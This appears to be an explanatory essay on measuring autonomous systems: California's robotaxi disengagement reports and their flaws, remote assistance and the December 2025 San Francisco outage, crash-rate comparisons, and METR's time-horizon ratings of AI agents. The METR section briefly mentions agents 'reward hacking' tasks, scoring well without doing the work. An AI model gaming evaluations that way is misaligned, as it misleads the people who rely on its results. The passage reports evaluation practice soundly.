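The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but Consumer Watchdog compared the companies and announced that Nuro's cars could not go 700 miles without human intervention. That claim mistakes an average for a maximum. If disengagements came at a constant rate of one every 646 miles, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than 700 miles.

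Chance can't explain the gap between Zoox and Waymo. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, but all of it lies above Waymo's, which runs from about 17,000 to 22,000. The gap could have come from differences in the software, the roads, the instructions to drivers or the way each company interpreted the rule.

### How a safer programme gets a worse figure

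Companies typically told their test drivers to take over if they had any doubt, as the blogger Brad Templeton explained in 4brad's *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*. What counts as a doubt varies between drivers and companies, and a company can change it by giving its drivers new instructions.

Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles on the same roads. Company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, while Company B tells its drivers to wait until they are sure something is wrong. Company B's drivers occasionally take over too late.

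| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors that would cause a crash if nobody acted | 20 | 40 |
| Takeovers that prevent a crash | 20 | 38 |
| Takeovers that turn out to be unnecessary | 380 | 12 |
| Crashes | 0 | 2 |
| Miles per disengagement | 250 | 2,000 |

Company B's software makes twice as many dangerous errors, and its cars have two crashes, yet its figure is eight times better. It could improve the figure by hiring less attentive drivers. Publishing the ratio therefore gave companies a reason to discourage takeovers, which were the main protection for everyone else on the road.

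Road choice can have almost as large an effect. If the same car needs a takeover every 500 miles in a city and every 10,000 miles on a motorway, a company that does 90% of its testing on motorways will average about 3,400 miles per disengagement, while one that does 90% in the city will average about 550. The reports listed the type of road for each disengagement, but they gave each car's miles only as monthly totals, so outsiders couldn't calculate a separate rate for city streets.

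Even a single company's trend is hard to interpret, because the roads and vehicles it tests can change from year to year. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell by two thirds in 2025. Its software may have got worse, or the company may have moved on to harder streets or a new vehicle. Once Waymo had a deployment permit, it could leave its paid service out of its reports, so the test miles it did report were more likely to be in places or vehicles that were new to its software.

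Apple's figures show how much miles per disengagement depends on what counts as a disengagement. Apple had been counting nearly every switch to manual driving, and its number for 2018 was about 1.1 miles per disengagement, which Robohub called "absolutely ridiculous". In July 2018 it began separately counting "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. By that count its cars went about 2,000 miles between disengagements, a roughly 1,800-fold difference that came largely from the narrower definition.

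The ratio also counts every disengagement equally, whether a driver takes over after brief unease about a cyclist or a software shutdown causes a crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car's driving software shut down, causing the car to hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. According to the California State Assembly's paper, a diagnostic check had probably flagged a trivial rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location.

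### Replaying the takeover in a simulator

Google tried to work out which takeovers had prevented a collision. After a test driver took over, its engineers recreated the scene in a simulator and let the software keep driving.

In its first report, which covered 424,331 miles from September 2014 to November 2015, Google said that its technology had detected a failure in 272 of the 341 disengagements. Drivers had taken over for safety in the other 69, and the simulator indicated that 13 of those would have ended in contact with something. The same log therefore gives three different figures:

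| What is counted | Number | Miles between them |
|---|---|---|
| All reported disengagements | 341 | 1,244 |
| Takeovers the driver chose to make | 69 | 6,150 |
| Simulated contacts | 13 | 32,641 |

Replaying takeovers in simulation corrects quite well for overcautious drivers. It would exclude Company A's 380 unnecessary takeovers, leaving 20 simulated crashes, compared with Company B's 38 simulated crashes and two real ones. Company A, the safer company, would then rank higher.

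The weakness is that the simulated result depends on a guess about what other people would have done. Suppose a car travelling at 12 metres per second is 24 metres from the point where a cyclist is about to cross its path, and the driver brakes. If the driver had not braked, the car would have reached that point in 2 seconds. A cyclist riding at 4 metres per second needs 1.95 seconds to travel the 7.8 metres that would get them clear, so the simulator records no contact. If the simulated cyclist is 10% slower, they need 2.17 seconds and the car hits them. The real cyclist might have seen the car and stopped, but the recording can't show whether they would have, because it only contains what they did after the car braked.

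A simulator can also repeat the software's mistakes. If engineers rebuild the scene from the objects the car detected, a pedestrian it failed to detect will be missing, so the simulation can't show a collision with that person. Replay also starts from a takeover, so it can't find errors that an inattentive driver let pass. Outsiders can't easily check for these problems because the company owns the recordings and the simulator, and the company has an interest in the result.

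### How many miles would be enough

Counting deaths would avoid these arguments over what matters, but deaths are rare. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without one, and its true rate is a constant λ deaths per mile. The probability of such a clean record is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ that makes this probability 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The same rule is why 30 hours without an intervention show only that the mean is above 10 hours.

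American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on its death rate is about 3/n, so it would need to drive about 275 million miles to bring that limit down to the 2013 rate. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. With one death, the limit would rise to about 4.7/n, and the fleet would need to drive roughly 435 million miles.

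That only shows that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would need to observe (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths to estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%. At the human death rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

By this standard, California's test miles are a tiny sample. If nobody had died in all 9 million miles of the last reporting year, the upper limit would be about 33 deaths per 100 million miles, 30 times the human rate. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by December 2025 (Chowdhry 2026, *Waymo*). Even with no deaths, those miles would only bring the upper limit down to 1.8 per 100 million.

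Less serious outcomes take fewer miles to test. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches them, though a real fleet is unlikely to go that far without one.

The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. The software engineer Lorenzo Strigini stressed this condition in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Developers update their software often, and strictly speaking each update starts a new count. Miles with a safety driver are also limited as evidence because they test the car and driver together, and the car will later drive on its own. Strigini still thought Kalra and Paddock were right about someone whose only evidence is accident-free driving.

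### The case for the old reports

Disengagements happen often enough for their rate to be estimated fairly precisely. Nuro's 244 disengagements give its rate to within about 13%, whereas estimating a death rate that precisely would take billions of miles of driving. The relevance of the disengagement rate is doubtful, though, and the reports could not provide the death rate that people really wanted.

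The disengagement reports were also, for most of those years, the only regular public figures on how often people had to take over from these cars. Companies filed them even when the results were unflattering. IEEE Spectrum valued them as a "unique glimpse" of how much each company was testing, where, and what was going wrong. They also showed which companies weren't testing. According to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 20 permit holders did no testing on public roads in 2023–24.

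The descriptions of what caused disengagements may have been more useful than the counts. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used them to draw up an initial classification of what goes wrong in automated vehicles, before turning to crash reports. It matters little for that purpose that one company's drivers took over more readily than another's.

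### What replaced them in 2026

California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that ended disengagement reporting. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a new set of measures to replace it. Companies had 120 days after the rules took effect to start reporting most of these measures.

| Event | Old rules | New rules |
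|---|---|---|
| A test driver takes over | Reported if the technology failed or safety required it | Reported if the driver was responding to a system failure |
| A driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane | No separate report | Reported if a person has to retrieve or drive it |
| Hard braking | Not reported | Reported during testing, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more |
| Miles driven | Testing only | Testing and deployment |
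| Crashes | Required for testing only | Testing and deployment |

Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A car that brakes sharply from 40 mph to 33 mph would barely qualify. Police can also issue a notice when a car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the DMV.

The change followed industry lobbying. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, written after public comments on an earlier draft, the California DMV accepted the companies' argument that disengagement reports were burdensome and full of routine events with no bearing on safety. The DMV repeated this in its *Final Statement of Reasons* and added that it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety performance.

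The companies were right that the ratio was a poor measure of safety. But the DMV also justified the change by saying the old rule had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine ones. The rule's text covered only failures and any takeovers needed for safety. If companies were reporting routine deactivations, the DMV could have told them not to. This mismatch between the rule's text and the DMV's description of it helps explain why companies' counts were so hard to compare.

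The new measure of takeovers still depends on a company's judgement. A reportable system failure is a malfunction that prevents the software from reliably doing its part of the driving, including cases where its performance is "degraded or inhibited". But software can also drive dangerously while working as designed, as Uber's did before the Tempe crash. If the same situation had arisen in California and the operator had braked in time, the old rule would have required a report because the takeover was needed for safety. Under the new rule, the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned.

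Hard braking is less open to dispute because the car's instruments can measure it. It isn't always a fault, since a car should stop sharply for a child. The count also misses cars that fail to brake at all, unless they crash. The DMV first planned to ask companies for the causes of each braking event, but decided this would be too much work for them. Companies must now report the type of object the software was braking for, along with the speeds and distances.

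The new rules also set minimum distances, which are short by Kalra and Paddock's standard. A company testing cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test without one. If it had no crashes in that distance, the 3/n rule would show only that its crash rate was below about one per 16,700 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles. The DMV also requires a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

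For driverless cars, the reports on stuck vehicles are probably the most useful addition. They must include how many minutes the car was stopped before a person drove it and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle. A count of disengagements showed neither. But a stop counts as an "immobilization" only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. If a car stops in a traffic lane for ten minutes, then drives off by itself after a remote worker suggests a way round the obstacle, the company doesn't have to report an immobilization.

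## Driverless cars and the remote staff who help them, 2018 to 2026

California first let companies test cars with nobody in the driver's seat in April 2018. Until then, companies could count disengagements, the times a test driver took over. A car with no driver can go thousands of miles without a disengagement even if remote staff help it every few minutes.

Suppose a driverless car stops behind a lorry that is unloading in its lane. In remote assistance, an employee in an office might look through the car's cameras and tell it that the lorry isn't about to move, or suggest a path around it, but the car still does its own steering and braking. In remote driving, the employee steers and brakes from the office. If neither works, someone has to go out and drive the car or tow it away, which is called roadside recovery.

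All of these count as interventions if they change what the car does. A request for help does not count if the car resolves the problem before anyone replies.

### What each company's staff can do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff helped their vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), but they did describe what the staff do. Markey's office published their replies, including *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from Aurora, which makes driverless lorries.

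| Company | Its name for the work | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Remote assistance | Give information and advice |
| May Mobility | Remote assistance | Suggest or approve choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour |
| Motional | Remote vehicle assistance | Approve the car's plan or suggest another |
| Nuro | Remote assistance | Give "limited, structured input" |
| Tesla | Remote assistance | Change the car's path, nudge it a short distance or, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |
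| Waymo | Remote assistance | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths |
| Zoox | TeleGuidance | Assess the scene and suggest a path |

Only Tesla said that its staff could drive a car remotely. Waymo has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. This is hard to distinguish from very slow remote driving, but Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

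The companies also disagree on what counts as an intervention. Tesla calls its operators' lesser commands "intervention actions" in its letter, while most of the others stress that their staff only advise. Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its system performs, because the cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. Waymo withheld both that number and the number of requests that staff answered, though its argument is a good reason to publish the second.

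Motional gave one trend, which was that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026. This doesn't show whether the total number of interactions fell. If the number of other interactions had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by almost 90%, but if it had grown tenfold, the total would have risen slightly.

Advice from remote staff can also do harm. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All the companies said that their vehicles would reject unsafe suggestions. A log of interventions could record that exchange as one successful answer.

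### Cruise's calls for help

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost permission to run driverless cars in California after one of them dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023. The New York Times then reported that workers intervened to help the company's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that staff were assisting the cars 2–4% of the time, and the company said a session typically occurred every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes Vogt as saying that the newspaper's figure counted the sessions that cars started, many of which ended before a person looked. If half ended that way, a person would have helped every eight to ten miles.

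Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. If that means one on duty, and the cars averaged 15 mph, the figures imply the following workload:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per car per hour | 3 | 3.75 |
| Sessions per assistant per hour | 45 | 75 |
| Length of a session | 19 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Share of the assistant's time in use | 30% | 80% |

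By the original fan-out formula, one person could handle 25 to 50 cars if each car needed attention 2–4% of the time. Cruise had fewer cars per person, which left staff some spare time for when several cars requested help at once.

The New York Times also reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car. This figure and the company's ratio of one remote assistant on duty per 15 to 20 cars can both be true. Keeping one desk staffed all week takes about four full-time employees, so the company's ratio means roughly one assistant employed for every four or five cars. The other operations workers would have had different jobs. The 1.5 figure is the better measure of labour costs. Measuring how often the cars needed help would require the number of requests the assistants answered, which Cruise did not give.

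### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, about half in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the fleet at 3,000 cars, which each week drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides in total. For each assistant on duty, there were about 43 cars, and the fleet drove about 340 miles and gave about 34 rides every hour.

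The figure of 43 cars per assistant includes any that were parked or charging. If cars averaged 15 mph, covering 4 million miles a week would mean about 1,600 were moving at any one time, or 23 per assistant, which is much closer to Cruise's ratio.

These figures don't show how often the cars needed help. Assistants who were busy half the time would answer one request for every 4 miles of driving if each took 20 seconds, or one for every 23 miles if each took two minutes. Some of their work, such as checking whether a car is clean, isn't about driving.

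Waymo said the average time from a request to an answer was "a matter of seconds". Its median one-way network delay was about 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treated the slower connection as a serious risk and cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 25 mph, a car travels nearly 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, so the delay would matter much more to someone steering it than to someone advising a stopped car. Waiting for an assistant to become free can take far longer, and the average response time gives little indication of the longest waits.

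### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they should go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers.

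A Waymo product director later told the city's supervisors that the cars had coped at first, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening, the system was getting more requests than it could handle. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the cars idled while they waited.

Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at a substation.

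Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, attributes the figure of more than 1,500 to Waymo data on stoppages, but SFCTA and KQED both describe it as the number of stalled cars. The same car could have stopped several times, so the number of cars was probably lower.

The average ratio of cars to assistants can't predict this, because it doesn't show whether the cars will need help at the same time. Suppose ten assistants look after 400 cars and spend half a minute on each request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every 40 minutes, which makes about ten requests a minute and leaves the assistants idle half the time. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in only about one minute in 600.

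Then the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every 4 minutes of driving. The ten assistants, who had seemed more than enough the day before, can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each of the 400 cars gets an answer once every 20 minutes. It drives for 4 of those minutes and waits for the other 16, so about 320 cars are waiting at any moment. Preventing the queue would take at least 45 assistants.

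Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out in a post for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

Waymo's explanation of the cause fits the other evidence, but its post described the results too favorably. It reported that the cars "successfully traversed" more than 7,000 dark signals and didn't mention the 1,593 long stops. A car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then crossed could be in both totals. The post also said Waymo had told its cars to pull over and park. A spokesperson later told KQED that the company knew of 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved, and two cases in which first responders had moved a car.

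Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. That seems mostly right, since the company kept more cars on the streets than its staff could help. But the software was also involved, because Waymo had designed it to request confirmation.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also said it had improved staffing for major incidents but would not tell the supervisors how many people it had added. Fewer requests for remote help would make the cars look more autonomous on any measure that counts such help. Whether the change makes them safer depends on how often the assistants had been preventing mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed.

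### California's standards for remote staff

Since 1 July 2026, California has required driverless car companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly. This applies to a dedicated telephone line and a voice link in the car, and the person answering must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes (Awan, 2026, *DMV updates AV rules to improve accountability*).

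The rules set separate standards for people who advise cars and people who drive them remotely. Both need training and a valid driving licence, but remote drivers must have held theirs for three years and have no penalty points for negligent driving. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can continue to use assistants in the Philippines. Markey's office had objected to this because foreign road rules differ, but getting a licence in another US state, such as Michigan, doesn't involve a test on San Francisco's streets either.

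Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift. The rules set no such limit for remote drivers of other vehicles.

The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but it doesn't apply to requests from the cars themselves. In the example with ten assistants, separate staff could answer every call from the fire service within 30 seconds while 320 cars waited in the street.

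The new reports on stuck cars would also omit most of the stops in a similar event, because they cover only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive. By Waymo's figures, people retrieved cars after only about 4% of the long stops in December.

### Crashes per million miles

Because little information about interventions is public, companies and researchers have turned to crash rates as evidence of safety. Waymo publishes the largest comparison, covering 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. It compares the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The crash numbers below come from its rates and percentages.

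| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag inflating in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |

Chance alone can't explain the gap, even though three serious crashes is a small number. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 9 crashes, and even nine would be about 85% fewer than expected.

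The human benchmark comes from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leave out motorways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. Dividing crashes by total miles would make a robotaxi that crashes every 100 miles look twice as bad as these drivers, even though it crashes as often as each of them.

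Police never hear about an estimated 32% of human crashes that cause injuries, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate, which favours Waymo. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't use the adjustment.

According to Quartz (2026), critics have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are too rare to compare well. Even if nobody had died in the 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate under the 3/n rule would still be about the human rate for 2013.

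The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on driving as it is now, so this is a fair comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis. A sober, attentive person with a new car would need a stricter benchmark to decide whether a robotaxi is safer than driving themselves. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are generally higher late at night.

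The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. These front-to-rear crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The totals don't show whether the Waymo car hit or was hit.

Crash rates are much better evidence of safety than miles per disengagement because they count harm directly, but they leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision. The 40-minute delay that Waymo's cars caused an ambulance doesn't count toward the company's crash rate, even if it injured the patient. Crash rates also measure the cars and their remote staff together, so a fleet with one assistant per car could have the same rate as a fleet with one per hundred cars.

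## Time horizons: rating agents by how long tasks take people, 2025 to 2026

The best-known measure for language-model agents uses the time a person would need for the same work. An agent's own running time is a poor guide to what it can do, because it might look up a fact in one run and debug a program in the next, whereas a robotaxi does much the same job all day.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, proposed rating agents by their time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR predicts that an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), explains that METR wanted a new scale because models outgrew each existing test so quickly that no single test could compare GPT-2,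 from 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025.

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, rated by how long they take people. Despite the name, it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, as METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, because they take fewer steps and write code more quickly. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a task that takes people two hours in half an hour, or fail at it in ten minutes.

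### Timing people, then agents

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience make timed attempts at the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. According to one blogger's review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success and counted them as failing if they hadn't finished after eight hours.

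METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finishes in 1 hour and another in 4, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, the agent attempts each task by itself, usually six or eight times, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. METR's staff check suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which the agent gets a good score without doing the task properly, and rescore them if necessary.

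### Fitting the curve

The last step is to fit a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the human time. The formula that METR uses can be written as:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. That probability is 50% when t equals h and 80% when (t/h)^β is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The curve is logistic on a logarithmic scale of time, where going from 1 minute to 2 is as big a step as going from 4 hours to 8.

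Suppose an agent attempts five tasks six times each, and each task takes people four times as long as the one before:

| Human time | Successes | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes 45 seconds | 6 of 6 | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 5 of 6 | 87% |
| 1 hour | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 of 6 | 13% |
| 16 hours | 0 of 6 | 2% |

The best-fitting curve is the one that makes these 30 results most probable. The results are symmetrical around the one-hour task, so h is 1 hour. A computer search gives a β of about 1.4, which puts the 80% horizon at 60 × (1/4)^(1/1.4), or about 22 minutes.

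If the agent had also failed once at the shortest task, the 50% horizon would drop to 47 minutes, but the 80% horizon would halve, to 11 minutes. The curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so even one flattens the whole curve.

METR found a stranger version of this effect in March 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When a METR analyst changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. The perfect record on short tasks made the curve steeper, and because few tasks were long enough to make Opus 4.6 fail, the steeper curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

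The two horizons therefore aren't separate measurements. METR has acknowledged that improving an agent's results on very hard tasks can lower its 80% horizon. One of its researchers wrote that a more flexible curve would be better, but that there were too few tasks to fit one well.

### From 50 minutes to a working week

In March 2025, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 50 minutes, up from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

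In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228. This more than doubled the number that would take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The change of tasks moved the estimates for models that had not themselves changed:

| Model | Original tasks, minutes | 2026 tasks, minutes | 95% confidence interval on 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
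| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Time horizon estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend got steeper. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

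Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. It also reports that, of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low.

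By then the tasks were too short to show where a very capable model's success rate should fall, since none was longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Such a measurement resembles a censored interval, because the test ended before reaching the agent's limit. Some analyses, including *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), leave models with such measurements out of their trends.

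In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assessed abilities that could speed up AI research itself. It added much longer tasks and some whose results no program can score. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was about 3.6 months.

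Results were weaker on work that depends on judgment. METR staff graded new tests of AI systems that models had designed and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on judgment tasks too, though. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". There were only a few judgment tasks, so it is hard to tell how fast models are improving on them.

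### If every minute carried the same risk

A 50% chance of success isn't much use to someone who wants to hand over a task without checking the result. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert the 50% horizon into horizons at higher reliability, in a paper titled *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*

Ord's model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet made a fatal mistake is equally likely to make one in each further minute of the task. The minutes are again those a person would need. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

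Probability of success = 0.5^(t/T50)

If each additional minute of task length adds the same risk of failure, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 71% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. The same assumption justified dividing operating hours by interventions, except that it applied to hours on the clock instead of task length.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any reliability. For 80%, t is T50 × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 of T50. GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes would convert as follows:

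| Chance of success | Share of the 50% horizon | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 0.32 | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 21 minutes |
| 95% | 0.074 | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 2 minutes |

METR's fitted curve provides a test of the second row. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Starting from the 50% figure, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, nearly twice METR's figure. Under that model, GPT-5 should fail at 12% of 25-minute tasks, compared with 20% on METR's curve.

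Part of the gap could come from the way METR fits its curve. Other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, which would be enough to remove GPT-5's misfit. But METR also estimated horizons for Opus 4.6 with several different curves, with and without the publicly available tasks, and with corrections for errors in the human times. In all eight combinations for which METR gives both horizons, the 80% horizon is 17% to 23% of the 50% horizon, compared with 18% for GPT-5. The constant-hazard model requires 32%, so it probably makes agents look too reliable on short tasks.

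One explanation is that the hazard falls during a task. An agent might be most likely to go wrong at the start, when it interprets the instructions and chooses an approach. Ord seems to have moved to this view in a February 2026 post, *Hazard rates for AI agents decline as a task goes on*.

But the hazard could appear to fall even if it were constant within every task. Suppose an agent can never do 10% of tasks, however short, perhaps because they need a skill it lacks, and has a constant hazard on the rest. If its 50% horizon is 137 minutes, its 80% horizon would be 27 minutes, close to GPT-5's 25. The impossible tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, which makes the hazard look higher there.

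### Bad luck or the wrong task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that METR's curve can't distinguish these explanations, since it combines results from different tasks. The paper proposes identifying the hazard by running an agent repeatedly on the same task.

METR's repeated runs suggest that a model's chance of success differs a great deal between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs of a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

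The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to retry a failed task. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success to 75%. If GPT-5's thirds are typical, and it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt raises that chance only to 58%. More attempts could never raise it above 67%, because the model always fails a third of the tasks. The user also has to recognise a success, which is easy for code with good tests but not for a research plan.

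The explanations diverge much more at 99% reliability. All of these models agree that GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes:

| Model | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 25 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Falling hazard (a Weibull curve) | 25 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Constant hazard, with 10% of tasks impossible | 27 minutes | None |

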